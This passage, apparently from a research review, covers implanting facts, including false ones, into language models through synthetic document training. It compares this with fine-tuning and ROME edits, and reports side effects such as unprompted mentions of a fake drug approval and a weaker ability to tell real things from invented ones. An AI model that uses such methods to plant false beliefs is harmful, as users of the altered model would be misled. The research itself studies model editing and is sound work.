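Document training and FT both lower $-\log P$ by gradient descent, but document training sums it over the tokens of thousands of documents instead of one target answer. Its success shows that gradient descent on output probabilities can produce more than a memorised reply, but not that it is better than a closed-form write, because the two methods used very different amounts and kinds of text.

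Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of varied text by generating sets of 40,000 documents from different numbers of prompts. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the same description. More variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in other contexts, so even a very large number of paraphrases is not enough.

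This makes sense because the weight change depends on the training text. Varied documents pair the fact with many different keys and can state it in both directions. They also include its consequences, so the training objective penalises a model that only repeats the answer.

The rank of the weight change seems to matter less. A single pass over the documents worked much worse with rank-1 LoRA matrices than with the usual rank of 64, but ten passes at rank 1 recovered strong performance. ROME's change is also rank 1, although it affects one matrix and LoRA usually affects many. A low-rank change can therefore hold a deeply integrated fact if the training text is rich enough.

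Without precautions, the method also made the model bring up the new fact in unrelated answers. For example, one model trained on a false story about a drug's approval mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data helped. Starting every document with a fixed marker and leaving that marker out of the loss also helped, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after the marker.

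The training can also disturb other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model extended the new belief to related questions but changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept those beliefs more reliably but did not always extend the new one. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that document training on a single fact made Qwen3 8B worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river.

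To avoid a separate training run for every set of facts, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of facts. They stated each document's fact in the prompt so that the model would also accept new facts placed there. The model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. But when users challenged its answers, it abandoned the new fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact alone.

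Document training might also make facts last longer. Wen and Zhang suggest that pre-trained facts survive fine-tuning because the model learned them from many different expressions, while an edit usually relies on one. If they are right, facts learned from varied documents should outlast ROME's edits. Slocum and colleagues challenged the model in conversation, which doesn't test whether a fact survives further training.
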